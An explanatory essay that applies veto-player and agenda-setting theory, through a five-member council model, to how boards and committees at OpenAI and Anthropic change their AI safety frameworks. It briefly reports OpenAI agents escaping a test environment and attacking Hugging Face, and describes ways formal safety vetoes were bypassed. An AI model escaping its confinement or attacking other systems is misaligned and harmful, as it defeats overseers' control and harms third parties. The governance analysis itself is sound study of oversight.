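# How committees with vetoes change, or fail to change, AI safety rules they have already agreed

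## What does a veto do to a rule that is already in force?

Developers of advanced AI systems work under a growing number of written rules about when they may train or release a system. Some are laws. Others are safety frameworks, published policies that specify which safeguards a developer must have in place before going further with a system that has a dangerous capability, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon. Both kinds need revising as the systems and the evidence about them change. A group, such as a company board or the member states of a union, usually does the revising. In many such groups, some members can block a decision on their own.

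Economists and political scientists have studied groups with vetoes since at least the 1970s, mostly in the context of legislatures and school budgets. They found that a veto protects whatever rule is already in force, whether strict or lax. A safety-minded member with a veto over a rule's wording can make a strict rule hard to loosen, but the veto is nearly useless to that member when the rule is lax, because it can only prevent changes.

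The *status quo* is the rule in force when the members vote, and the *default* is what will apply if they fail to agree. The two are usually the same, but they differ when a deadline or an expiry date means that failure to agree leaves the members with something else, such as no rule at all. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) writes "status quo" throughout but concedes that "default solution" would be more accurate. A *veto holder* is a member whose consent is needed for a decision to pass, and the *proposer* is the member who chooses which change goes to the vote. *Tightening* a rule means requiring more of a developer before it may train or release an AI system, and *loosening* a rule means requiring less.

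People also use the word "veto" for two different powers. A release veto lets its holder block the release of a single system, while a text veto lets its holder block changes to the wording of the rule. Suppose the rule requires outside testing for biological risks, and a new model has passed the tests. A trustee with a release veto can still hold the model back without changing the rule. A trustee with only a text veto cannot. She can stop her colleagues from deleting the testing requirement, but she cannot add to it. A trustee who used a release veto every time would in effect be running a stricter rule of her own, but only until she left. Gridlock, as political scientists use the word, comes from text vetoes.

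### A council of five

In a hypothetical council, five members set the strictness of a release rule on a scale from 0, where the rule requires nothing, to 10, where hardly any system could meet it. The members' preferred levels range from 2 to 6 in calm conditions, and a serious incident later raises each of them by 3.

| Member | Preferred level, calm | Preferred level, after an incident |
|---|---|---|
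| Developer (veto) | 2 | 5 |
| Investor | 3 | 6 |
| Expert | 4 | 7 |
| Regulator | 5 | 8 |
| Safety Trustee (veto) | 6 | 9 |

A change needs three of the five votes, including the Developer's and the Trustee's. Members care only about the distance between the rule and their preferred level, so in calm conditions the Expert dislikes a rule of 2 exactly as much as a rule of 6. A member who is indifferent between a proposal and the current rule votes yes.

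Suppose the rule in force is 4 and conditions are calm. The Developer prefers 2, so it vetoes any number above 4. A proposal of 5, for example, would please the Regulator and the Trustee but leave the Developer three steps from its preferred level instead of two. The Trustee prefers 6 and vetoes 3, or any other number below 4, for the same reason, so the rule stays at 4.

The same argument works for any starting rule from 2 to 6, inclusive. This range is called the *gridlock interval*. No proposal can replace a rule within it because, for any proposed change, some necessary member prefers the existing rule. A rule can therefore stay in place even when most members want to change it. Four of the five members want a stricter rule when it is at 2, and four want a looser one when it is at 6, but neither majority can change it.

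The council can change a rule that lies outside the interval. A member whose preferred level is *p* accepts anything between the status quo, *q*, and its mirror image on the other side of *p*, 2*p* − *q*. If the rule is 1, the Developer accepts anything up to 3. The Trustee and the Investor also accept that whole range, so the council can tighten the rule. If the rule is 8, the Trustee accepts anything down to 4, and the council can loosen it.

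After the incident, preferred levels run from 5 to 9, and so does the gridlock interval. The status quo of 4 lies below that interval, so the council can replace its rule. The Developer accepts anything from 4 to 6 by the mirror rule, and the other four members also accept everything in that range, so any proposal between 4 and 6 would pass unanimously.

Whether the rule changes depends on the size of the shock. If the incident had raised every member's preferred level by only 1, the Developer would have wanted 3, which is still looser than the existing rule of 4. The rule would have stayed the same, although all five members had become more worried. A rise of 2 would have left the Developer wanting exactly the existing rule. The shift has to be larger than 2 to move the rule, and that threshold depends only on the Developer, however alarmed the Trustee is.

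### Who writes the proposal

Any number from 4 to 6 would pass, so the outcome depends on who makes the proposal. The Trustee wants 9 but proposes 6, because it knows the Developer will accept nothing higher. The Developer accepts 6 because it is as far from its preferred level of 5 as the current 4 is, and ties pass. The Developer would itself propose 5, which everyone else prefers to 4. The remaining members, like the Trustee, would propose 6, which is the Investor's favourite and the closest the Expert and the Regulator can get to theirs.

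*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) examines local referendums on public spending in which an official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fall-back budget applies. If rival proposals could compete, the budget would settle at the median voter's preferred level. But when the fall-back is below that level, a sole proposer who wants more money can push spending above it, up to the point where a majority would rather have the fall-back. A lower fall-back lets the proposer push spending higher. If the fall-back is already at or above the median voter's preferred level, the proposer can't raise spending any further.

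In Romer and Rosenthal's example, a highway department proposes to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the voters will approve. If it is bad enough, they will approve a sum that every one of them thinks too high. Romer and Rosenthal also show that voters can be better off when the official may levy some tax without asking them, because the official can then no longer threaten to leave them with nothing.

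The council has the same property. The next table lists different rules that could be in force when the incident happens, and the rule that results from each once preferred levels have risen by 3.

| Rule in force | Trustee proposes | Developer proposes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |

When the Trustee proposes, the laxest starting rule in the table leads to the strictest final rule. The Developer now wants a rule so far from 2 that it will accept 8 as a replacement. A starting rule of 5 is exactly what the Developer wants, so it stays. A safety advocate who fought for a moderate rule before the incident would therefore end up with a weaker rule than one who had been stuck with a lax rule and then got to write the replacement. This result covers only one vote after one shock, and it ignores any harm the lax rule did in the meantime.

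A change to Oregon's school funding rules later tested the theory. Before 1987, when voters rejected a school district's levy, its spending often fell back to zero or close to it. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in cash terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that the safety net sharply limited districts' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fall-back. This evidence is good of its kind because the default changed while the take-it-or-leave-it procedure stayed the same. But it comes from mass elections, where voters can't bargain as members of a small committee can.

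A default that differs from the status quo can give the proposer even more. In calm conditions, nobody can change a rule of 4. But suppose the rule lapses unless the council renews it, so that the default is 0. The Developer, as proposer, gets 2, its favourite. The Trustee, as proposer, gets 4, because 4 is as far from the Developer's favourite as having no rule. If the default is 10 instead, the Trustee will accept anything down to 2, so the Developer again gets 2 if it proposes, and the Trustee gets 6 if she does. Either default breaks the gridlock and lets the Developer, as proposer, cut the rule from 4 to 2. Romer and Rosenthal warned of something similar when Congress was considering a bill to make federal programmes seek fresh authorization at least every five years. They argued that, for programmes a majority was unwilling to lose, the threat of a zero budget might strengthen the agencies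 the bill was supposed to discipline.

The analysis so far assumes that the proposer makes one offer and knows what the veto holder will accept. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) drops both assumptions. In its complete-information benchmark, as in the council example, a proposer whose ideal is far enough away gets an outcome twice as far from the status quo as the veto holder's ideal. This is how the Trustee got from 4 to 6 with a Developer who wanted 5. When the proposer is unsure of the veto holder's ideal and can keep making offers, the veto holder has a reason to reject proposals it would otherwise accept, in the hope of a better one. In some equilibria, the proposer loses most of its power as a result.

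In others the proposer does about as well as if it could commit in advance to a sequence of offers, by using what Ali and colleagues call leapfrogging. It first makes a modest proposal that only a reluctant veto holder would accept. If the veto holder refuses, the proposer infers that it is dealing with a more willing one and asks for more. So the 6 is best read as what the Trustee can get when she knows the Developer's preferences and the Developer expects no second offer.

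### Whose vote matters, and how many vetoes

The council's rules name two veto holders, so a proposer knows whose consent to win. In many bodies nobody holds a formal veto, and the voting threshold determines whose consent is needed. Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* builds a theory of American lawmaking on this observation. A bill's fate often depends on whether it has enough votes to end a filibuster (the Senate practice of blocking a vote by prolonging debate) or override a president's veto, rather than on whether it has a bare majority. Both require more than a bare majority, so if legislators are lined up from left to right, the deciding vote belongs to someone away from the centre. Political scientists call such a legislator a pivot.

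In the model set out in teaching slides from the University of Georgia, the median legislator proposes a bill, the filibuster pivot blocks it or lets it through, and the president signs or vetoes it. After a veto, the override pivot decides whether the veto stands. An existing policy stays in place if it lies between the filibuster pivot on one side and the override pivot or the president on the other.

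The council example shows that gridlock depends little on formal vetoes. If the council replaces both vetoes with a requirement of four votes out of five, then in calm conditions tightening a rule of 3 or more fails because the Developer and the Investor vote no. Loosening a rule of 5 or less fails because the Regulator and the Trustee vote no. The gridlock interval therefore runs from 3 to 5, and the Investor and the Regulator become the pivots.

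Krehbiel (1996), in *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock*, argues that supermajority procedures cause gridlock under all but extreme conditions. Gridlock therefore occurs even when one party holds both the presidency and Congress, although people commonly blame it on divided government. A change in preferences can break it. Wikisum's *Krehbiel*, part of an archive of old graduate-school notes, gives the example of a newly elected president, who shifts the gridlock interval and leaves some existing policies outside it, where they can be changed. Lawmaking surges, then slows as fewer of those policies remain. For a committee that sets AI safety rules, an AI incident would shift preferences as the election does in this example.

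Summaries of the theory differ on how big the resulting changes should be. According to Wikisum, they should be mostly small, while in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, policy often swings dramatically when it changes. The council example suggests that both can be right, because a rule just outside the interval moves a little and a rule far outside it can move a long way, as the jump from 2 to 8 did. How well the theory fits Congress is still disputed, partly because the usual evidence is roll-call votes, and the agenda that Krehbiel wants to explain also determines which votes take place.

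Tsebelis asks more broadly how the number of veto holders and the distance between them affect the chance of any change at all. He calls the set of alternatives that could defeat the status quo its winset. An additional veto holder can remove alternatives from the winset but never add any, so the status quo is at least as stable as before. Moving two veto holders farther apart along the same line shrinks the winset in the same way. In calm conditions, a council deciding by simple majority with no vetoes has only one rule that nobody can replace, the Expert's preferred rule of 4. If the Developer has a veto, the range of rules that nobody can replace runs from 2 to 4. If the Trustee has one as well, it runs from 2 to 6, or from 2 to 8 if the Trustee prefers 8 instead of 6.

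A committee can add veto holders without making its rules harder to change. Tsebelis (2000) describes an "absorption rule" in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, under which a new veto holder whose position lies between those of existing ones changes nothing. If the Investor, the Expert and the Regulator also get vetoes, so that all five members have one, the gridlock interval is still 2 to 6, because these three are in the middle and accept anything that both the Developer and the Trustee accept. To judge how rigid a committee is, one therefore needs to know which veto holders hold the two outermost positions.

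Tsebelis uses the European Union as an example. Until 1987, its Council of Ministers in practice decided by unanimity, which gave each government a veto. The Single European Act introduced qualified majority voting that year, and hundreds of laws completing the single market followed within five years. The governments that signed the Act presumably also wanted the single market, so the change in voting rule can't fully explain those laws.

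Greater stability also reduces the power to propose. Tsebelis (2002) points out in *Veto Players* that the smaller the set of changes that could pass, the less it matters who controls the agenda. If the status quo lies inside the gridlock interval, no change can pass, so the right to propose has no effect. Tsebelis does not call stability good or bad because that depends on whether one likes the status quo, and he adds that he has "been surprised by how often people ignore this tautology."

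The single scale from 0 to 10 probably makes the council look more rigid than a real body would be, because a real safety framework has many parts. A developer that refuses stricter tests alone might accept them in exchange for lighter reporting. With two issues to trade, two veto holders can often find a package that both prefer to the existing rules.

### The vote after this one

A larger omission is how one vote affects later ones. Romer and Rosenthal say they study a single vote, not a sequence of votes. Krehbiel's model also takes the status quo as given and covers only one round of play. This is a serious gap for a body that revises its own rules, because whatever it adopts today is the status quo at its next meeting.

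After the incident, the Trustee proposed raising the rule from 4 to 6, and the Developer, indifferent between the two, voted yes. After a year without trouble, everyone's preferred level returns to where it began. The gridlock interval is again 2 to 6, with the rule at its upper end. The Developer now wants 2 but can't get the rule lowered, because the Trustee prefers 6 and will veto any loosening. Had the Developer voted no, the rule would still be 4. A Developer that foresaw this might well have voted no during the emergency, even though voting yes made it no worse off that day.

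Chen and Ordeshook (1998), in *Veto games*, model repeated votes. Every member has a veto, the members take turns or draw lots to propose, and each accepted proposal becomes the next starting point. The proposer's advantage shrinks because the others can hold out for what they would get by waiting. A status quo can still last forever, however unfair it looks, if no change would suit every member. But the members' preferences never change in this model, so no member has reason to fear being left with an emergency rule after the emergency ends.

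## Who can block a change to an AI company's safety rules?

The five-member council's rules name its two veto holders, but at a real AI company a reader has to identify them from the safety framework, the corporate charter, the rights attached to each class of shares and, in OpenAI's case, agreements with state officials. As of late 2026, a committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but it is unclear whether that committee can also stop the company from rewriting its safety framework. At Anthropic, an outside trust has no direct power to block a model release or a change to the framework, although it chooses most of the directors.

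### OpenAI's chief executive and the committee above him

OpenAI calls its safety framework the Preparedness Framework. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place decides whether the model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Under the April 2025 version of the framework, the group also reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership decides, so the group cannot veto a release or a change to the framework.

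OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls it. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand extra safeguards for a model or halt its release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.

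The committee has a *one-way veto*. It can hold back a model that the framework permits, but nothing in the memorandum allows it to release a model in breach of the framework.

The committee has used its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reports that the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified about this in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman. Kolter said that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that he had met no pushback. How the committee's power would fare in a serious dispute is harder to judge, because a delay that nobody resists probably does the company little harm, and the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed or why.

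The committee's power to veto changes to the framework's text is less certain. The memorandum lists six things the company may not do without the Foundation's written approval, including changing its mission, changing its corporate governance guidelines and selling material assets, but rewriting the safety framework is not one of them. OpenAI separately agreed to give the committee a contractual right to approve company actions "relating to safety and security". A new safety framework seems to be such an action, but Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets the phrase. If the contract doesn't cover the framework, the committee could respond to a looser framework only by halting releases one at a time.

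Neither kind of veto can make the company update an outdated framework. OpenAI's framework provides for a review at least once a year, but according to Not For Private Gain, it was still unchanged 17 months after April 2025. In August 2026, after a serious incident, OpenAI promised an update.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be confined to a test environment got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not released the models involved, so a veto over releases could not have prevented the attack. The committee is also responsible for overseeing how OpenAI develops its models, but it is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures of confinement.

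The same people also sit on both sides of the committee's veto. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain counted Kolter as the only Foundation director who was not also a director of the company. This is an extreme case of Tsebelis's absorption rule, because a second board made up of the same people adds no constraint when they have already said yes once. Speaking about these shared directors, Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

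Paul Christiano soon joined Kolter as a second exception. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he announced that he would serve on the Foundation's board and its safety committee. Christiano is a well-known researcher on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. He puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He may well want stricter rules than most of his fellow directors do, but he has only one vote on the committee that holds the veto.

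### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, and its first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a review that lasted more than a year. OpenAI changed its plan under pressure from both offices, and in October 2025 each agreed not to object if certain conditions were met.

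The committee's power to halt releases is one of these conditions. Another is that, on safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. The committee must remain part of the Foundation. Its chair may attend every meeting of the company's board but may not be a member, and within a year at least one other Foundation director had to be off that board too. Christiano attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

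The attorneys general had something close to a veto over a single transaction, and they used it to obtain rules that still apply after it. Their remaining powers are weaker. OpenAI's nonprofit must give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a cut in its own rights over the company's board. It must also give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. An attorney general could not stop such a change by refusing consent and would probably have to go to court.

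California has one true veto over a text, because neither side can terminate its memorandum with OpenAI without the other's written consent. But that veto doesn't cover the Preparedness Framework, which is a separate document. The memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to notify anyone before loosening the framework.

### Two ways to get past a formal veto

Before this committee existed, OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor at the time, ran a joint Deployment Safety Board that had to approve either company's release of models above a certain level of capability. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 model in its Bing search engine in India without waiting for the board's review. Microsoft confirmed this in 2024, after Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, described it to the *New York Times*. The board could not veto the test because nobody brought it the decision.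 The conditions that the attorneys general set in 2025 give the joint board no role and rely on the Foundation's committee.

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit used its formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal right to do this, and no investor had the right to overrule it. Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Four days after the dismissal, Altman was set to return, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

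Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute what happened when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety. Although the board was not blocking a dangerous release, the crisis is the best available evidence of how staff and investors can weaken a formal power. The board never lost its legal right to refuse to take Altman back, but the employees changed what would happen if it refused. At first, refusing meant that OpenAI would carry on under a new chief executive. Within days, it meant that Altman and most of the staff would probably do the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority.

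In the previous section's terms, the staff had changed the default. Suppose the council's rule is 6, conditions are calm, and the Developer wants 2. Ordinarily the Trustee vetoes any loosening and the rule stays at 6. But suppose the Developer's engineers threaten to leave for a rival that has no release rule, so that if the Trustee refuses, the rule for their work will be 0. She likes every other number on the scale at least as much as 0, so she accepts 2. The rule falls by four points even though she still has her veto.

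A veto is therefore more likely to survive pressure if using it does not give the people it blocks a good reason to leave. So the power of OpenAI's committee to hold back one model for a few weeks seems more likely to survive than the old board's power to dismiss the chief executive. A long halt to the company's most important product would be a harder test. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. If it does, many more investors will have a stake in whether the committee's veto survives.

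### Anthropic's trust chooses directors

Anthropic's safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the October 2024 version, which the company has since replaced, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes to the policy. The board of directors approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with no financial stake in the company. The two executives also decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release, and only notified the board and the Trust before going ahead. Because these procedures are part of the policy, a board that can amend the policy can amend them too, so control of the board matters more in the long run than the procedures do.

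The real power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is its ability to choose and remove directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how Anthropic, when it set up the Trust, gave the trustees a special class of shares that let them elect a gradually increasing number of directors. By November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading on the stock market, the trustees could appoint and remove four of its seven directors.

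Accounts differ on what else the Trust can do. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the Trust can stop company decisions. NDTV Profit, working from the prospectus, finds only the power over board seats and notes that the Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) adds that the prospectus expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, but it comes from Popular AI, an anonymous newsletter and so a weaker source. Bilanz's account could be consistent with the other two if the Trust stops decisions through the directors it elects.

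Choosing directors is in one respect a stronger power than a veto. A trust that can replace a majority of the board can in principle get a rule tightened by electing directors who want that, whereas a veto holder can only keep the rule already in force. The equivalent in the council would be letting the Trustee choose who holds the Developer's seat.

The trustees' power to choose directors is also slower and less certain than a veto. Directors owe legal duties to the company and may disagree with the trustees who chose them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors may balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, must leave shareholders' finances out of safety decisions. Anthropic could also release a model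 long before the trustees had replaced any directors. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement in the prospectus to leave release decisions to the board.

How much the Trust constrains Anthropic depends largely on what the trustees want. Four of the five seats were filled in October 2026. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees as the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks this looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. If he is right, the trustees may want rules about as strict as Anthropic's managers do, and the Trust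 would then add little constraint, whatever its formal powers.

### The founders' vote, and how to change the structure

Anthropic's seven co-founders hold the other large block of power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes five classes of shares, one of which consists of a single share held by a company the founders own. As Lichtenberg explains, this share carries 50.1% of the votes on nearly everything shareholders decide, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Anthropic can issue any number of new shares without reducing that percentage. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

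The founders' company also has an unusual default. If most of the founders cannot agree, it splits its votes in the same proportions as the public shareholders. If one founder left and the remaining six divided three against three, the public shareholders would in effect decide the outcome. A founder who expected the public to agree with them would then have less reason to compromise.

The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their company for 90 days. The Standard reports that directors will then serve three-year terms, with only about a third of the board up for election at a time. Companies have traditionally used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers. The Trust's share has no expiry date.

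The original 2023 design allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The votes needed to change the Trust were the only new finding of even moderate importance in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a LessWrong post about the company's charter before the listing. According to Stokel-Walker, changes under the 2026 structure need substantial agreement from several parties. More specifically, thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together. Employees have their own class of shares for this purpose, with votes on a limited set of matters. The number of these shares each employee gets depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity, and the shares expire when the founders' share does.

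If this reading is correct, the Trust is roughly like an American president whose veto stands unless Congress votes to override it. The employees whose votes would decide an override have pledged stock to charity, so they may care more about the company's mission than ordinary shareholders do, though a higher share price would also mean more money for their charities. The override ends when the founders leave, so the Trust should become harder to remove over time.

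In 2023, OpenAI's employees and its chief executive defeated the board by threatening to leave. Anthropic's founders and employees would have a lawful way to do something similar, by winning a vote. They wouldn't need to threaten to resign, so a sudden collapse like that of OpenAI's board is less likely. It also means that the Trust cannot count on its formal powers in a dispute with a united company.

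### A duty to publish changes

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, also applies to both companies but gives nobody a veto. It requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

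A developer can change its rules without permission and may publish its reasons after the change takes effect. It must give reasons whether it tightens or loosens a rule. In the council, the law would leave the gridlock interval unchanged, since everyone who could pass a proposal before could still pass it. The law would discourage the Developer from loosening a rule if it cared about having to defend the decision in public. It also makes it riskier to quietly ignore a rule without changing its text, because the law penalizes a developer that breaks its own published framework.

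But developers decide what goes into that framework. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. For example, the newer document mostly covers models OpenAI deploys externally, while the older one also covers models used inside the company. If the law applies only to the newer document, OpenAI could loosen a promise that appears only in the older one without having to publish a justification.

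The table shows who holds which power. The entries on the framework and on releases for Anthropic's executives and board follow the company's October 2024 policy.

| Body | Changing the safety framework | Releasing a model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chief executive | Decides | Decides |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advises | Advises |
| OpenAI Foundation's safety committee | May have a veto, depending on an unpublished contract | Can halt a release or demand safeguards |
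| OpenAI Foundation's board | Appoints and removes the company's directors | Acts through its committee |
| Attorneys general | No veto; California receives notice of changes to the committee's authority | No direct power |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Propose | Decide |
| Anthropic's board | Approves | Informed beforehand |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Consulted; elects four of seven directors | Informed beforehand |
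| Anthropic's founders, as shareholders | Elect the other three directors | No direct power |

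## Why would members refuse a change that all of them want today?

Economists call the status quo endogenous, or more plainly an *inherited status quo*, when each decision becomes the starting point for the next vote. A member then has to consider both whether a change suits present conditions and whether she could reverse it once conditions shift again. If she thinks she couldn't, she may vote against a change she wants today.

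*Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper 2016) models this problem, and an earlier draft with the same title (Dziuda and Loeper 2011) illustrates it with public spending. During a recession, all parties may want the government to spend more. But fiscal conservatives know that they will want to cut spending when the economy recovers, and that their opponents may then block the cuts, so they may refuse the increase even though they agree that the recession calls for it. Their opponents have the same reason to refuse cuts during a boom. The worry is realistic, because more than half of the US federal budget continues from year to year unless Congress acts.

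### The council looks one step ahead

The five-member council faces this choice after its incident. The rule in force is 4, the Developer wants 5, and everyone else wants more than 5. A Developer that thinks only about today would accept any rule up to 6.

Now suppose the Developer expects calm to return. When it does, the Developer will want 2 again and the Trustee will want 6. Let *w* be the weight the Developer gives to the calm period relative to today, so that *w* = 0 means it ignores the future and *w* = 1 means the two periods count equally. Any rule from 4 to 6 that the council adopts now will last into the calm period, because the Trustee will veto any loosening.

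The Developer can add up how far the rule will be from its preferred level in each period. If it refuses to tighten, the rule stays at 4, which is one step too lax today and two steps too strict later, for a total loss of 1 + 2*w*. If it accepts some rule *x* of 5 or more, its loss is (*x* − 5) today plus *w*(*x* − 2) later. The strictest rule it will accept is the one that makes these two totals equal:

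*x* = (6 + 4*w*) / (1 + *w*)

The strictest rule the Developer will accept depends on *w*, the weight it gives to what it will want later. This rule is 6 when *w* is 0, 5.33 when *w* is 0.5, and 5 when *w* is 1. At *w* = 1, the Developer is indifferent between all the rules from 4 to 5, because each step of tightening moves the rule one step closer to what it wants now and one step further from what it will want later. When *w* is above 1, the later loss is bigger than today's gain, so the Developer refuses any tightening. The rule stays at 4, although all five members, including the Developer, would prefer a stricter one today.

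A Developer that cares equally about every month has a weight above 1 whenever the calm period is longer than the emergency. If the emergency lasts three months and the calm lasts three years, its *w* is 12. If it could write the rule alone, this Developer would loosen the rule to 2 even in the middle of the emergency.

The Trustee has the same problem when a rule becomes too strict. Suppose the rule is 5, and a better testing method lowers everyone's preferred level by 2, so that she wants 4 and the others want even less. She expects new models to defeat the test soon. She will then want 6 again, but the Developer will veto any tightening. If her *w* is above 1, she refuses to loosen the rule at all, even though all five members want it loosened today.

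Each side refuses because the other could veto a later change. If the Trustee could bind herself to let the rule fall back to 4 when calm returned, the Developer would accept 6 today whatever its *w*. A sunset clause would have the same effect.

### When both members look ahead

The council calculation has only two periods, and only one member at a time looks ahead. Dziuda and Loeper's model has an endless series of votes and two members who both look ahead and must both consent to any change. The members choose between only two policies, left and right, which here can stand for a lax rule and a strict one.

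Before each vote, conditions shift and each member learns how much she now prefers the strict rule, measured by a number *θ*. She gets a payoff of *θ* if the strict rule applies and −*θ* if the lax one does, so a positive *θ* means that she prefers the strict rule today. If both members vote for the same rule, it applies; otherwise the existing rule stays. Whichever rule applies becomes the status quo for the next vote. Members discount each later period by a factor *δ* between 0 and 1, which is higher for more patient members.

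Suppose that *V*(strict) is what a member expects to get from all future votes if the next one starts from the strict rule, and *V*(lax) is what she expects if it starts from the lax one. She votes for the strict rule when

*θ* + *δV*(strict) > −*θ* + *δV*(lax).

This is the same as voting for it when *θ* is greater than a threshold *c*, where

*c* = (*δ*/2) × [*V*(lax) − *V*(strict)].

A member with a threshold of zero votes for whichever rule she prefers today. If her threshold is positive, she votes for the strict rule only when she prefers it by more than that amount, because she does not want it to be the existing rule when the committee next votes.

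The inherited rule affects what happens at the next vote only if the members disagree then. If both vote for the strict rule, they get it regardless of where they started. In the simplest version of the model, where members draw new preferences from the same distribution before every vote, this makes the equilibrium threshold

*c* = *δP*(*c* − *m*), or equivalently *c* = −*m* × *δP*/(1 − *δP*).

Here *P* is the probability that the two members vote differently, and *m* is the member's average *θ* when they do. The fraction *δP*/(1 − *δP*) equals *δP* + (*δP*)² + (*δP*)³ + …, which adds up the chances that the inherited rule will survive one more vote, two more votes and so on, with less weight on later votes. The longer a rule is likely to last, the more a member will give up today to have the right one in place.

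Suppose the Trustee always leans further towards the strict rule than the Developer does. Then whenever they vote differently, she votes for the strict rule. Her *m* is positive, which makes her threshold negative, and the Developer's threshold is positive. This is true even if both of them prefer the strict rule on average. A Developer that usually favours strict rules will still vote with a bias towards lax ones, because it needs the inherited rule to protect it only when it disagrees with the Trustee. Dziuda and Loeper call this bias partisanship, and it depends on a member's preferences relative to the other member's.

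Under a fixed default, the same rule applies after every failed vote, whatever the members decided last time. Neither member has to protect a starting point for future votes, so both thresholds are zero. Under an inherited status quo, the thresholds move apart, so under some conditions both members prefer the same rule but vote differently. Disagreement is therefore always more common than under a fixed default.

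It can be much more common, because higher thresholds make disagreement more likely, which raises the thresholds further. A worked example (not from Dziuda and Loeper) shows how fast this happens. The Trustee's *θ* averages 0.4 and the Developer's averages −0.4. Before each vote, a common shock, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, moves both by the same amount.

| Default and patience | Trustee's threshold | Developer's threshold | How often they vote differently |
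|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed default | 0 | 0 | 31% |
| Inherited status quo, *δ* = 0.8 | −0.26 | 0.26 | 49% |
| Inherited status quo, *δ* = 0.9 | −3.6 | 3.6 | Over 99.9% |

The members' underlying preferences do not change across the three rows, and the members want the same rule 69% of the time. At *δ* = 0.9 the Developer votes for the strict rule only after a shock four standard deviations above normal.

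Members also vote differently from one another more often when more votes are still to come. In an earlier draft, Dziuda and Loeper (2010) solve a version of the model with a known last vote. In that vote, members have no later votes to consider, so both thresholds are zero. In the vote before it, they protect themselves against disagreement in the last one, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier vote. With the numbers in the table and *δ* = 0.9, members vote differently 31% of the time in the last vote, 39% in the one before it and 57% in the tenth from the end. A committee that expects to govern a rule indefinitely would therefore be more obstructive than one about to hand it over.

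### Members who are almost the same

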